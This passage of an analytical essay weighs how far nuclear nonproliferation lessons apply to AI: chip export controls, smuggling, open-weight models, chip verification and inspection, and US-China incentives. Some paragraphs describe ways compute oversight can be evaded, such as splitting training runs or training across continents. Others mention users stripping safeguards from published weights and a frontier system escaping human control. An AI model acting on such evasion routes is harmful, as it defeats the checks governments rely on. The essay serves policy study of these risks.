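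Waltz's prediction about military spending has also held up poorly. He expected new nuclear states to spend less on their armed forces because a small deterrent would make large conventional forces unnecessary, and he gave Pakistan as an example. India and Pakistan still maintain large conventional forces. According to *Conflicts That Leave Something to Chance*, a 2025 journal article, NATO and the Soviet bloc spent enormous sums preparing for a conventional attack throughout the Cold War. Governments apparently did not trust nuclear deterrence as much as Waltz thought they should.

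### From a few nuclear states to many

Waltz's strongest evidence is that no two nuclear states have fought a full-scale war, and nobody has used a nuclear weapon since 1945. This record is encouraging, but it is compatible with quite high risks. If the chance of nuclear war had been 1 percent every year since 1949, when a second country acquired nuclear weapons, there would still have been a 46 percent chance of getting through all 77 years without one. With a yearly risk of 3 percent, the chance would have been about one in ten. The record makes a yearly risk of 10 percent very hard to believe, but risks of 1 percent and 0.01 percent are both consistent with it.

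The number of pairs of nuclear states that could go to war grows faster than the number of states. Nine states form 36 pairs, while 25, the highest figure in Kennedy's warning, would form 300. Most pairs have no quarrel, so the number of hostile pairs matters more. In the table, each hostile pair has an assumed 0.25 percent chance of nuclear war every year, independent of the other pairs.

| Hostile nuclear pairs | Chance of at least one nuclear war in a year | Chance over 20 years |
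|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1% | 18% |
| 10 | 2.5% | 39% |
| 30 | 7% | 78% |

The 0.25 percent figure is invented, but it is consistent with the historical record, because four hostile pairs with that risk would have had a 46 percent chance of avoiding nuclear war since 1949. A risk small enough to go unnoticed among a few rivals could therefore become very large if there were many more of them.

Waltz might object that the risk for each pair is much closer to zero, or that it would fall as states gained experience. A country surrounded by nuclear states might also be more careful than one with a single rival. But Cimbala (2017) warns in *Nuclear Proliferation in the Twenty-First Century* that several regional rivalries at once may be harder to manage than the Cold War was. A state with three nuclear neighbors may not know who attacked it, and weapons bought to deter one of them can alarm the other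 two. More of the nuclear states would also be in the inexperienced years that Horowitz found most dangerous.

The countries that have the bomb today are also not a random sample. If Hymans and Braut-Hegghammer are right, many of the governments that failed to build one failed because their institutions were weak. Managing an arsenal safely for decades requires many of the same abilities as building it. If bombs became easy to make or buy, the new owners would probably include governments less able to look after them, and the good record of the first nine would be an even weaker guide to how they would behave.

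Arms Control Wonk's *Kenneth Waltz* (2009), a blog post, calls the debate unfair because Sagan has to be right only once, while Waltz has to be right every time. This asymmetry makes Sagan hard to refute, since he can attribute any number of peaceful years to luck, but it still gives governments a good reason to act on his view. If they wrongly believe Sagan, some countries will fight conventional wars that a bomb might have prevented, whereas several cities could be destroyed if they wrongly believe Waltz, and they could not easily take the weapons back afterwards.

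## How far the nuclear precedent applies to AI

People who fear dangerous AI systems often want to limit their spread as governments limited the spread of nuclear weapons. The comparison became common in 2023, when the UN Secretary-General and the leaders of OpenAI, among others, suggested an AI version of the IAEA. That year Carl Robichaud, a nuclear policy specialist, also looked for lessons in the history of nonproliferation. These early pieces are now mainly of historical interest, because most of the evidence on how fast AI capabilities spread came later.

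Whether the precedent applies depends on what one wants to keep from spreading. Helen Toner (2025), in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, distinguishes two targets. A "frontier target" is the most advanced systems at any given moment, which only a few companies can build. A "fixed-capability target" is one dangerous ability, such as helping a novice attack a power grid or make a virus, whichever model provides it. Nuclear methods look fairly promising for the first and poor for the second.

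### Compute as the counterpart of fissile material

AI's closest equivalent to fissile material is compute, the specialised chips and data centers that developers need to train and run models. Compute is physical, expensive and hard to make. A typical data center that draws one gigawatt, about the output of a large nuclear reactor, costs $38 billion up front, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* estimates that the AI company Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. A year of spending at that rate would be of the same order as the cost of the whole Manhattan Project.

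Advanced AI chips also have few suppliers. Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024) reports that each dual-use item on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's list has between six and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making advanced AI chips depend on one to three companies. Nvidia dominates chip design, TSMC of Taiwan makes most of the advanced chips, and TSMC relies on machines from a single Dutch company, ASML. The most advanced AI chips are fewer than one in 400,000 of all chips, so controls on them would affect almost no other electronics.

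*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that governments should treat AI chips as they treat enriched uranium. The paper cites a correlation of over 95 percent between the compute that went into a model and its performance on standard tests. That figure probably overstates how much chips alone determine performance, because newer models tend to have both more compute and better training methods, and a correlation cannot separate their effects.

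Another difference is that plutonium remains useful to a bomb maker for decades, while AI chips fall behind within a few years, so a company that wants to stay at the frontier has to keep buying them. Belfield counts this as an advantage for control, because buyers cannot evade a ban by stockpiling. However, better methods keep reducing the compute needed for a given result, while the amount of enriched uranium needed for a simple bomb has not fallen comparably.

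In *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn conclude that AI has no "excludable" input, meaning one that its holders can keep from everyone else. They accept that a few companies dominate chipmaking today but consider this temporary, since China has strong reasons to catch up. Belfield expects this dominance to last longer, because the supply chain took decades and trillions of dollars to build and several near-monopolies have survived attempts to compete with them. Even a temporary advantage could matter if it lasted through the years when governments most wanted to restrain AI development, but it could not support a treaty of indefinite length, like the NPT since 1995.

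### Copies of a finished model

Training a model produces a large file of numbers called its weights. Anyone who has the file can copy it. Developers of open-weight models publish the weights, while developers of closed models keep them secret and sell access to the model.

Many bomb programs were stopped or slowed by a lack of skill or good organisation, an obstacle that copying a model's weights removes. Pakistan had foreign blueprints but still had to learn how to build a bomb, and the failed projects Hymans studied often had money and equipment but were poorly managed. A group that obtains a model's weights can use the model without being able to train one. It needs chips to run the model, but far fewer than the developer needed to train it.

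The cost of running a model of a given ability is also falling very quickly, though estimates of the rate vary widely with the test and the level of performance. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites one study in which the cost fell by a factor of 24.5 a year on one mathematics benchmark and 3.2 on another, and an analysis by the research group Epoch AI that put the yearly factor between 10 and 1,000. If the cost fell tenfold each year, a task that costs $1,000 today would cost $10 in two years.

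These figures all measure the cost of using a model, so they do not show that training a new frontier model is getting cheaper. But someone who wants a given level of capability does not have to train a frontier model.

Open-weight models are only months behind closed ones. Epoch AI found that the best open models had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January 2026 on its own capability index. The gap may be wider in practice. *How far behind are open models?* estimated it at four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten months on private ones, whose questions developers cannot see in advance. According to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*, the best open models that run on a consumer graphics card trailed the frontier by a year or less.

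Kemp thinks the basic centrifuge came within reach of most states in the 1970s and 1980s, decades after the first enrichment plants. If a dangerous AI capability instead takes one year to spread from the largest data centers to home computers, technical difficulty delays its spread but gives little lasting protection.

However, a model's test score does not show how much harm people could do with it. Someone using a model to help make a biological weapon still has to do the laboratory work, and tacit knowledge may be as much of an obstacle there as it was for bomb builders. Horowitz and Kahn said in 2025 that it was uncertain whether AI posed a real or hypothetical danger of helping unskilled people make such weapons. Toner took the danger more seriously, citing OpenAI's statement that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats.

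### The chip export controls

The United States began restricting exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and tightened the rules a year later. The controls also cover chipmaking equipment, and Japan, the Netherlands and other allies have joined in. Belfield calls this the beginning of a nonproliferation regime for chips. Like the Nuclear Suppliers Group, it depends on a few supplier countries following the same policy.

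US export policy has shifted. According to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026), President Trump announced in December 2025 that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers if 25 percent of the proceeds went to the US government. In January 2026 the Commerce Department began considering licenses for such chips case by case. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) reports that by November Nvidia had stopped selling AI chips to China despite having American approval.

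The original controls also left a gap that has no close nuclear equivalent. A government that uses a foreign enrichment plant to make bomb material has to take delivery of the uranium, but Chinese companies could rent restricted chips in other countries and move only data. In November 2026, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security announced a rule to stop them from using data centers in third countries to get around the limits (BIS 2026).

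The rule took effect on 19 November. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule requires a license for advanced chips in data centers that provide "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. It also requires licenses to export advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand because of the risk of diversion, but exempts qualifying companies headquartered in the United States from this requirement.

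Many restricted chips have got past the controls. Belfield wrote in 2024 that most assessments found relatively little diversion. But the research firm SemiAnalysis says its data shows that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have reached China, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). New data centers of that capacity would cost about $57 billion, based on Epoch AI's cost estimates. The chips may be spread across several sites and owners, but no buyer of nuclear equipment smuggled on anything near this scale. On 3 December, senators publicly questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about the smuggling.

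It is hard to say how much the controls have slowed China. According to *How far behind are open models?*, the gap between open and closed models was smallest in January 2025, around the time the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model. Chinese developers could therefore still produce very capable models more than two years after the controls began, whether with domestic, smuggled, rented or legally purchased chips. But without the controls, they might have had several times as much compute and taken the lead. We can't observe what would have happened without the controls, just as we can't observe what would have happened without the NPT. One strong model also doesn't show how many people or companies China's chips can serve.

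The new rule may have more effect, since it covers rented chips and shipments through more countries. SemiAnalysis counts $12.58 billion of AI cloud business delayed or canceled since the rule was issued. It also expects Chinese companies to move training to China and keep running their finished models abroad. If they do, the rule will make training more dependent on domestic and smuggled chips, which American officials find harder to monitor than a rented data center in Malaysia.

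### Demand for AI

Most governments never tried to build a bomb, and this low demand was probably the main reason there were few nuclear states early on. Demand for AI is not similarly low. Horowitz and Kahn describe AI as a general-purpose technology with uses in nearly every industry, whereas nuclear energy supplies less than 10 percent of the world's energy and its most important political use is in weapons. A government that gave up advanced AI would lose much of the technology's economic and scientific value, while giving up the bomb requires giving up very little else.

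Horowitz and Kahn add that even one crude bomb changes a country's position, while the value of AI rises gradually with its performance. This makes it hard to agree on where a treaty should set its limit. The NPT can forbid members to make any nuclear explosive, but an AI treaty would have to choose some level of ability or compute and revise it as methods improved. Companies and governments just below the limit would also keep gaining from small improvements. Horowitz and Kahn allow that superintelligence, AI far better than humans at almost everything, might give its first owner a lasting advantage, which would create a clearer line, but they consider this unproven.

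Demand for particular harmful uses is much lower. Almost no government wants terrorists to have help making a virus, and a norm against providing such help is plausible. But a norm works less well when a few people who ignore it can cause great harm, and anyone can get published model weights, including those people.

Alliances might have a closer counterpart in AI. American allies gave up nuclear programs partly because they could rely on American protection, and a country might likewise accept limits on its own AI development in return for reliable access to an ally's chips and models. The ally could then also threaten to cut off supply. Miller found that countries with nuclear energy programs depended on foreign fuel, and the need for new chips could create a similar dependence. A cutoff would hurt a country's efforts to train better models, but would not stop it from running those it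 already had.

### An NPT and an IAEA for chips

Belfield proposes using access to chips to persuade countries to accept oversight. Each participating government would first regulate its own developers, for instance by requiring a risk assessment before any training run that exceeds a set number of arithmetic operations, most commonly 10^26 when he wrote. An International AI Agency would then set common standards, monitor whether participants followed them and help spread the benefits of AI, much as the IAEA promotes peaceful nuclear energy.

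Members of a "Secure Chips Agreement" would enforce the standards by refusing to export large quantities of advanced chips to any country the agency had not found compliant. Belfield models this on the export rule in Article III of the NPT. A country that lost access could regain it by following the rules. The agreement would need few active participants at first, because the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea control most of the supply chain.

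Belfield acknowledges several drawbacks to the agreement. It would encourage smuggling, domestic chip industries and methods that need less compute. Like the NPT, it would divide countries into those allowed a dangerous capability and those denied it, and large importers such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates might resent the limits. It could also increase tension with China. He replies that the existing export controls already have most of these effects without offering China any way to get the controls lifted. This is a reasonable argument for preferring the agreement to the current policy, but a weaker one for preferring it to no controls.

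Belfield's plan could begin with chip tracking. He suggests a registry of every transfer of an advanced chip, starting with reports from only six companies, including Nvidia, TSMC and Microsoft. Auditors would then check a random sample. If an owner declares 100,000 chips but has secretly passed on 1,000 of them, auditors who check 300 at random have about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one missing. If the owner has passed on only ten, the chance is about 3 percent. Sampling is therefore likely to detect a loss large enough to supply a data center, but not the loss of a handful of chips.

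Chips could also help inspectors verify their location. An inspector's computer sends a chip a coded message to which only that chip can produce the right reply, and measures the delay. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometers in a thousandth of a second. A chip that replies within four thousandths of a second must therefore be within 600 kilometers of the computer, since the signal has to go there and back. A slow reply is less informative, because either distance or a poor connection could cause the delay.

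### What inspectors could and could not verify

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates the readiness of 20 technical measures for monitoring and controlling chips. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) covers the harder problem of verifying limits on research. The table combines their assessments, with a final row on model weights.

| Question for inspectors | Possible method | Readiness | Main weakness |
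|---|---|---|---|
| Does a large data center exist? | Electricity use, infrared images | Available now | Cannot tell AI from other heavy computing |
| Are declared chips where the owner says? | Visits, registry, timed signals | Visits now, the rest fairly soon | Misses chips that nobody declared |
| Is a cluster of chips training a model? | Software that recognises training | Available now if the owner cooperates | Little testing against owners who disguise the work |
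| How much computing did training use? | Counters inside chips, cryptographic proofs | Needs research and development | No working prototype of secure counters |
| Are researchers developing better methods? | Interviews, code reviews, whistleblowers | Varies | Small experiments leave almost no trace |
| Who has copies of the weights? | No equivalent of nuclear accounting | None | A thief can copy a file without removing it |

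Ansari finds that the measures a treaty would need most are the least mature. Secure counters could take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread enough, so a treaty that relied on them could not work fully before the early 2030s. By then chip production may be less concentrated. Governments could start with inspections and a registry, but these would give them less assurance about how the chips were being used.

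This resembles the IAEA's position in Iraq before 1991, when inspectors could check only what the government had declared. Secret enrichment leaves particles that inspectors can find later, but chips leave no such trace. A large data center does use a lot of power and give off heat, and Hendrycks and colleagues think satellites could easily find an undeclared one. That may be right for a gigawatt site, but a developer could split the work among smaller sites.

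Companies have trained models of up to ten billion parameters (the numbers in the weights) across several continents over ordinary internet connections, though it is unclear whether such methods can keep up with the most advanced models. Ansari thinks such training threatens the assumption behind compute controls that important training runs happen in places inspectors can find.

Inspection would not have to be perfect. Ansari recommends aiming for chips that show evidence of tampering, much as the IAEA relies on seals that reveal when somebody has opened a container. A national laboratory might be able to defeat the protection on one chip, but doing this by hand to thousands would be impractical. The more serious danger is that a government could alter the chips during design or manufacture, before inspectors saw them.

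### What the United States and China would have to want

The superpowers cooperated on the NPT because each feared the spread of bombs to the other's allies. Coe and Vaynman argue that the superpowers could enforce the treaty only because most other states complied voluntarily. Current chip controls differ because their main target is one of the two powers whose cooperation an AI agreement would need.

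*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. One of them, by Boudreaux and colleagues, contrasts the NPT with the Baruch Plan of 1946, an American proposal for international control of nuclear technology. The Soviet Union rejected the plan because it seemed designed to preserve American dominance. The NPT became possible only after the two superpowers could destroy each other and both saw an advantage in keeping the bomb from other countries. China could see an agreement that made American chip controls permanent much as the Soviet Union saw the Baruch Plan.

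Belfield thinks an agency of American allies is more likely than one that includes China. Such an agency could set standards and prevent some smuggling. But it could not stop Chinese companies from publishing model weights, and a few months later other countries could download from China much of what the agency had kept from them.

The most plausible shared interest is keeping dangerous capabilities from terrorists and other "rogue actors", as Hendrycks and colleagues propose. A simplified example with invented numbers shows what this would require. Suppose each power gains 1 point in influence and customers if its companies publish the weights of a dangerous model, and each loses 4 points to misuse if anyone publishes such a model. Each cell in the table lists the American result first.

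| | China withholds | China publishes |
|---|---|---|
| **United States withholds** | 0, 0 | −4, −3 |
| **United States publishes** | −3, −4 | −3, −3 |

If each power expects the other to withhold its model, it does best by withholding too, because misuse of a published model would harm its own citizens. This makes cheating less tempting than in the earlier example of superpowers arming their allies, where each side had a reason to cheat whatever the other did. But if one power publishes, the other gains nothing by holding back and may as well publish too. An agreement would therefore require each power to be confident that the other, and any third country able to produce a similar model, will also withhold.

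The example also depends on both powers believing the danger is serious. If a government thinks it would lose only half a point from misuse, it gains by publishing regardless of what the other does. Boudreaux and colleagues similarly doubt that the major powers will reach an agreement until they share an understanding of what makes AI stable and of how restraint would benefit them all. Tests of what models can do might help create such an understanding, if both governments trusted the results.

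A second interest the powers may share is preventing a destabilising race between them. Hendrycks and colleagues think fear of sabotage already discourages such a race. In their view, if one country seemed close to an AI system that would let it dominate the others, or that it might lose control of, its rivals would disable the project with cyberattacks or, in the extreme, by bombing data centres. They call this "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", by analogy with nuclear "mutual assured destruction".

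Sabotaging a rival's AI project has more in common with the Israeli attacks on Iraqi and Syrian reactors than with Cold War deterrence. A nuclear state retaliates after an attack that everyone can see, but here a government has to decide in advance which training project is dangerous enough to attack. It could easily be wrong, or it could act too late. Hendrycks and colleagues recognise part of this problem, and suggest inspections to help countries tell a dangerous project from a data center that serves ordinary customers. Fear of sabotage might give both powers a reason to accept inspectors, but it might also lead them to hide or disperse their data centers, as Iraq did with its nuclear work after the Israeli attack in 1981.

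Recent policy has moved away from cooperation. The United States tightened its chip controls just as President Trump was preparing to meet President Xi Jinping, as Outlook India's *US-China AI Chip War* (2026) reported in November. Rivalry does not rule out an agreement, since the superpowers negotiated the NPT while they were enemies. But neither was then trying to stop the other from obtaining nuclear technology.

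### Inspection without watching everyone

Nuclear inspectors rarely need to watch private citizens. They measure material and visit sites, and only a few dozen states ever considered building a bomb. An AI agreement could work in much the same way if it covered only frontier training, because governments could then, in Belfield's view, focus on the five to ten biggest companies.

The nuclear precedent can still be relevant to AI even though companies, not governments, own most data centers, because private companies also run many nuclear power plants. The NPT binds governments, which require the plants to admit inspectors. The American nuclear regulator has stationed its own inspectors at every US nuclear power plant since 1978, and Scher suggests placing auditors in AI companies similarly. Another proposal that Belfield discusses, by Robert Trager and colleagues, would have an international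 body certify each country's regulation, as in civil aviation, instead of inspecting companies directly.

Monitoring can also expose less confidential information than one might expect. A cloud company can report how many chip-hours a customer has used without reading the customer's data. Belfield describes a test in which auditors send coded questions to randomly chosen chips, and a late answer suggests that the chip may be busy with an undeclared training run. Hendrycks and colleagues think AI systems might eventually inspect a developer's code on site and report only whether it followed the rules. But Ansari warns that perfect privacy and perfect verification are incompatible, so any real system will give up some of each.

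Rules against evasion lead to more monitoring of customers. According to an analysis that Ansari cites, a developer could in theory have divided the training of BLOOM, an earlier large model, into 58 jobs small enough to escape attention. Cloud companies could detect this only by sharing information about their customers. Nvidia has announced that it will make some cloud companies verify the identity and location of people using its advanced chips, according to *Nvidia touts new export control as Huang readies for US Congress hearings* (2026). Banks make similar checks to prevent money laundering. The burden of these checks is modest if they apply only to very large customers, but it grows as the threshold falls to include universities and small firms.

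Controlling research would require watching people. Scher reports that developers created about half of the new methods in two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, using less computing power than eight Nvidia H100 chips provide. Eight such chips are more than most consumers own but too few for inspectors to detect reliably. He therefore considers 28 other measures, including monitoring software on researchers' computers, interviews, sting operations and lie detectors, which he notes scientists have not found reliable.

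Scher estimates that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance the frontier of AI research, so a system for monitoring that research would not have to cover whole populations. It would still be far more intrusive than nuclear safeguards, which can detect plutonium production at a plant without monitoring what its engineers think or write. If AI systems take over most research, governments could monitor them with fewer legal objections, but AI systems are also easier to copy and hide than human experts.

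Trying to restrict a fixed level of AI capability raises the most serious surveillance problem. Toner asks readers to imagine that the amount of uranium needed for a small nuclear weapon kept falling. At first governments could watch enrichment plants, but eventually they would have to watch anyone with enough land, because ordinary soil contains a little uranium. She thinks AI is following this pattern, since a task that once needed a world-class cluster can often run on a good home computer a couple of years later. Keeping such a capability restricted indefinitely would require governments to monitor ordinary computers, and would probably fail anyway.

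A method that works tolerably well against a few governments can fail against a large population, because more attempts make it more likely that some will succeed. Suppose inspectors stop 95 percent of attempts. If ten governments try to build a bomb, there is a 40 percent chance that at least one succeeds. If 1,000 individuals try to misuse a widely available model, about 50 would get through, though some of them would be incompetent and most could do far less damage than a nuclear state.

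Inspectors can avoid mass surveillance only while the dangerous work needs a large data center or a small group of known specialists. Hendrycks and colleagues have a stronger case for restricting chips and closed weights, because those restrictions apply mainly to companies. They also want AI developers to build in safeguards against harmful requests. Such safeguards intrude less than monitoring private computers. But once a developer has published a model's weights, users can remove its safeguards, and governments cannot recall the copies.

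### Using the delay

Toner instead proposes treating the time between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability as an "adaptation buffer", which defenders can use to prepare for what attackers will soon be able to do. She suggests helping power and water companies improve their computer security, screening orders for synthetic DNA, stockpiling protective equipment and developing vaccines that work against many viruses. She also favors limited measures to delay the spread, such as keeping the newest models closed for a time.

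Delaying the spread of AI can be more useful than delaying the spread of nuclear weapons was. Delaying the bomb mainly gave diplomats and intelligence services more time, because nobody has found a reliable defense against a nuclear attack on a city. If AI hacking tools spread more slowly, companies have time to repair their software, which can make the tools less dangerous when they arrive.

But if open-weight models are only about four months behind, the buffer is much shorter than most of these preparations require. Governments cannot develop a broad vaccine or rebuild a power company's computer systems in four months. Toner also wants better forecasting, because the buffer could start earlier if tests showed that a capability was coming before any model fully had it. She accepts that very fast progress, or several new threats at once, could overwhelm the strategy.

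Toner applies this argument only to misuse. If the danger is that a frontier system escapes human control, preparing for its wide availability comes too late, and restrictions on the largest data centers are more relevant. She therefore thinks export controls and chip-based verification could be useful for frontier systems, but considers them hopeless for stopping somebody with eight graphics cards in a basement. She disagrees with Hendrycks and colleagues mostly about using them for that second purpose.

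### What the analogy is good for

Horowitz and Kahn would abandon the nuclear framework and instead improve existing institutions and standards for each use of AI. They name the International Civil Aviation Organization and the US Food and Drug Administration as better models. This approach suits many ordinary risks, such as an unreliable medical AI system. It is less convincing as a response to a government that hides a dangerous project, because these bodies mostly deal with companies and countries that have commercial reasons to meet the standards.

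Hatz argues that the comparison can be useful even where the two technologies differ. It provides concepts such as deterrence and examples of failure such as the Baruch Plan. It also shows that governments have seriously considered ambitious international controls, which may make them more willing to discuss similar ideas for AI. None of this requires copying the NPT or the IAEA. However, Hatz's review covers only works that explicitly draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, so it is better evidence of how researchers use the analogy than of whether their advice would work.

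Toby Ord, whose study Hatz reviews, points out that Soviet spies obtained important secrets from the Manhattan Project despite its strict security. He concludes that an AI developer could not count on secrecy to keep its lead and leave safety work until the last moment, because rivals would be close behind. Theft of model weights would make the problem worse, because a rival with enough chips could run a stolen model almost immediately, whereas the Soviet Union still needed four years to build its bomb after Fuchs handed over the design.
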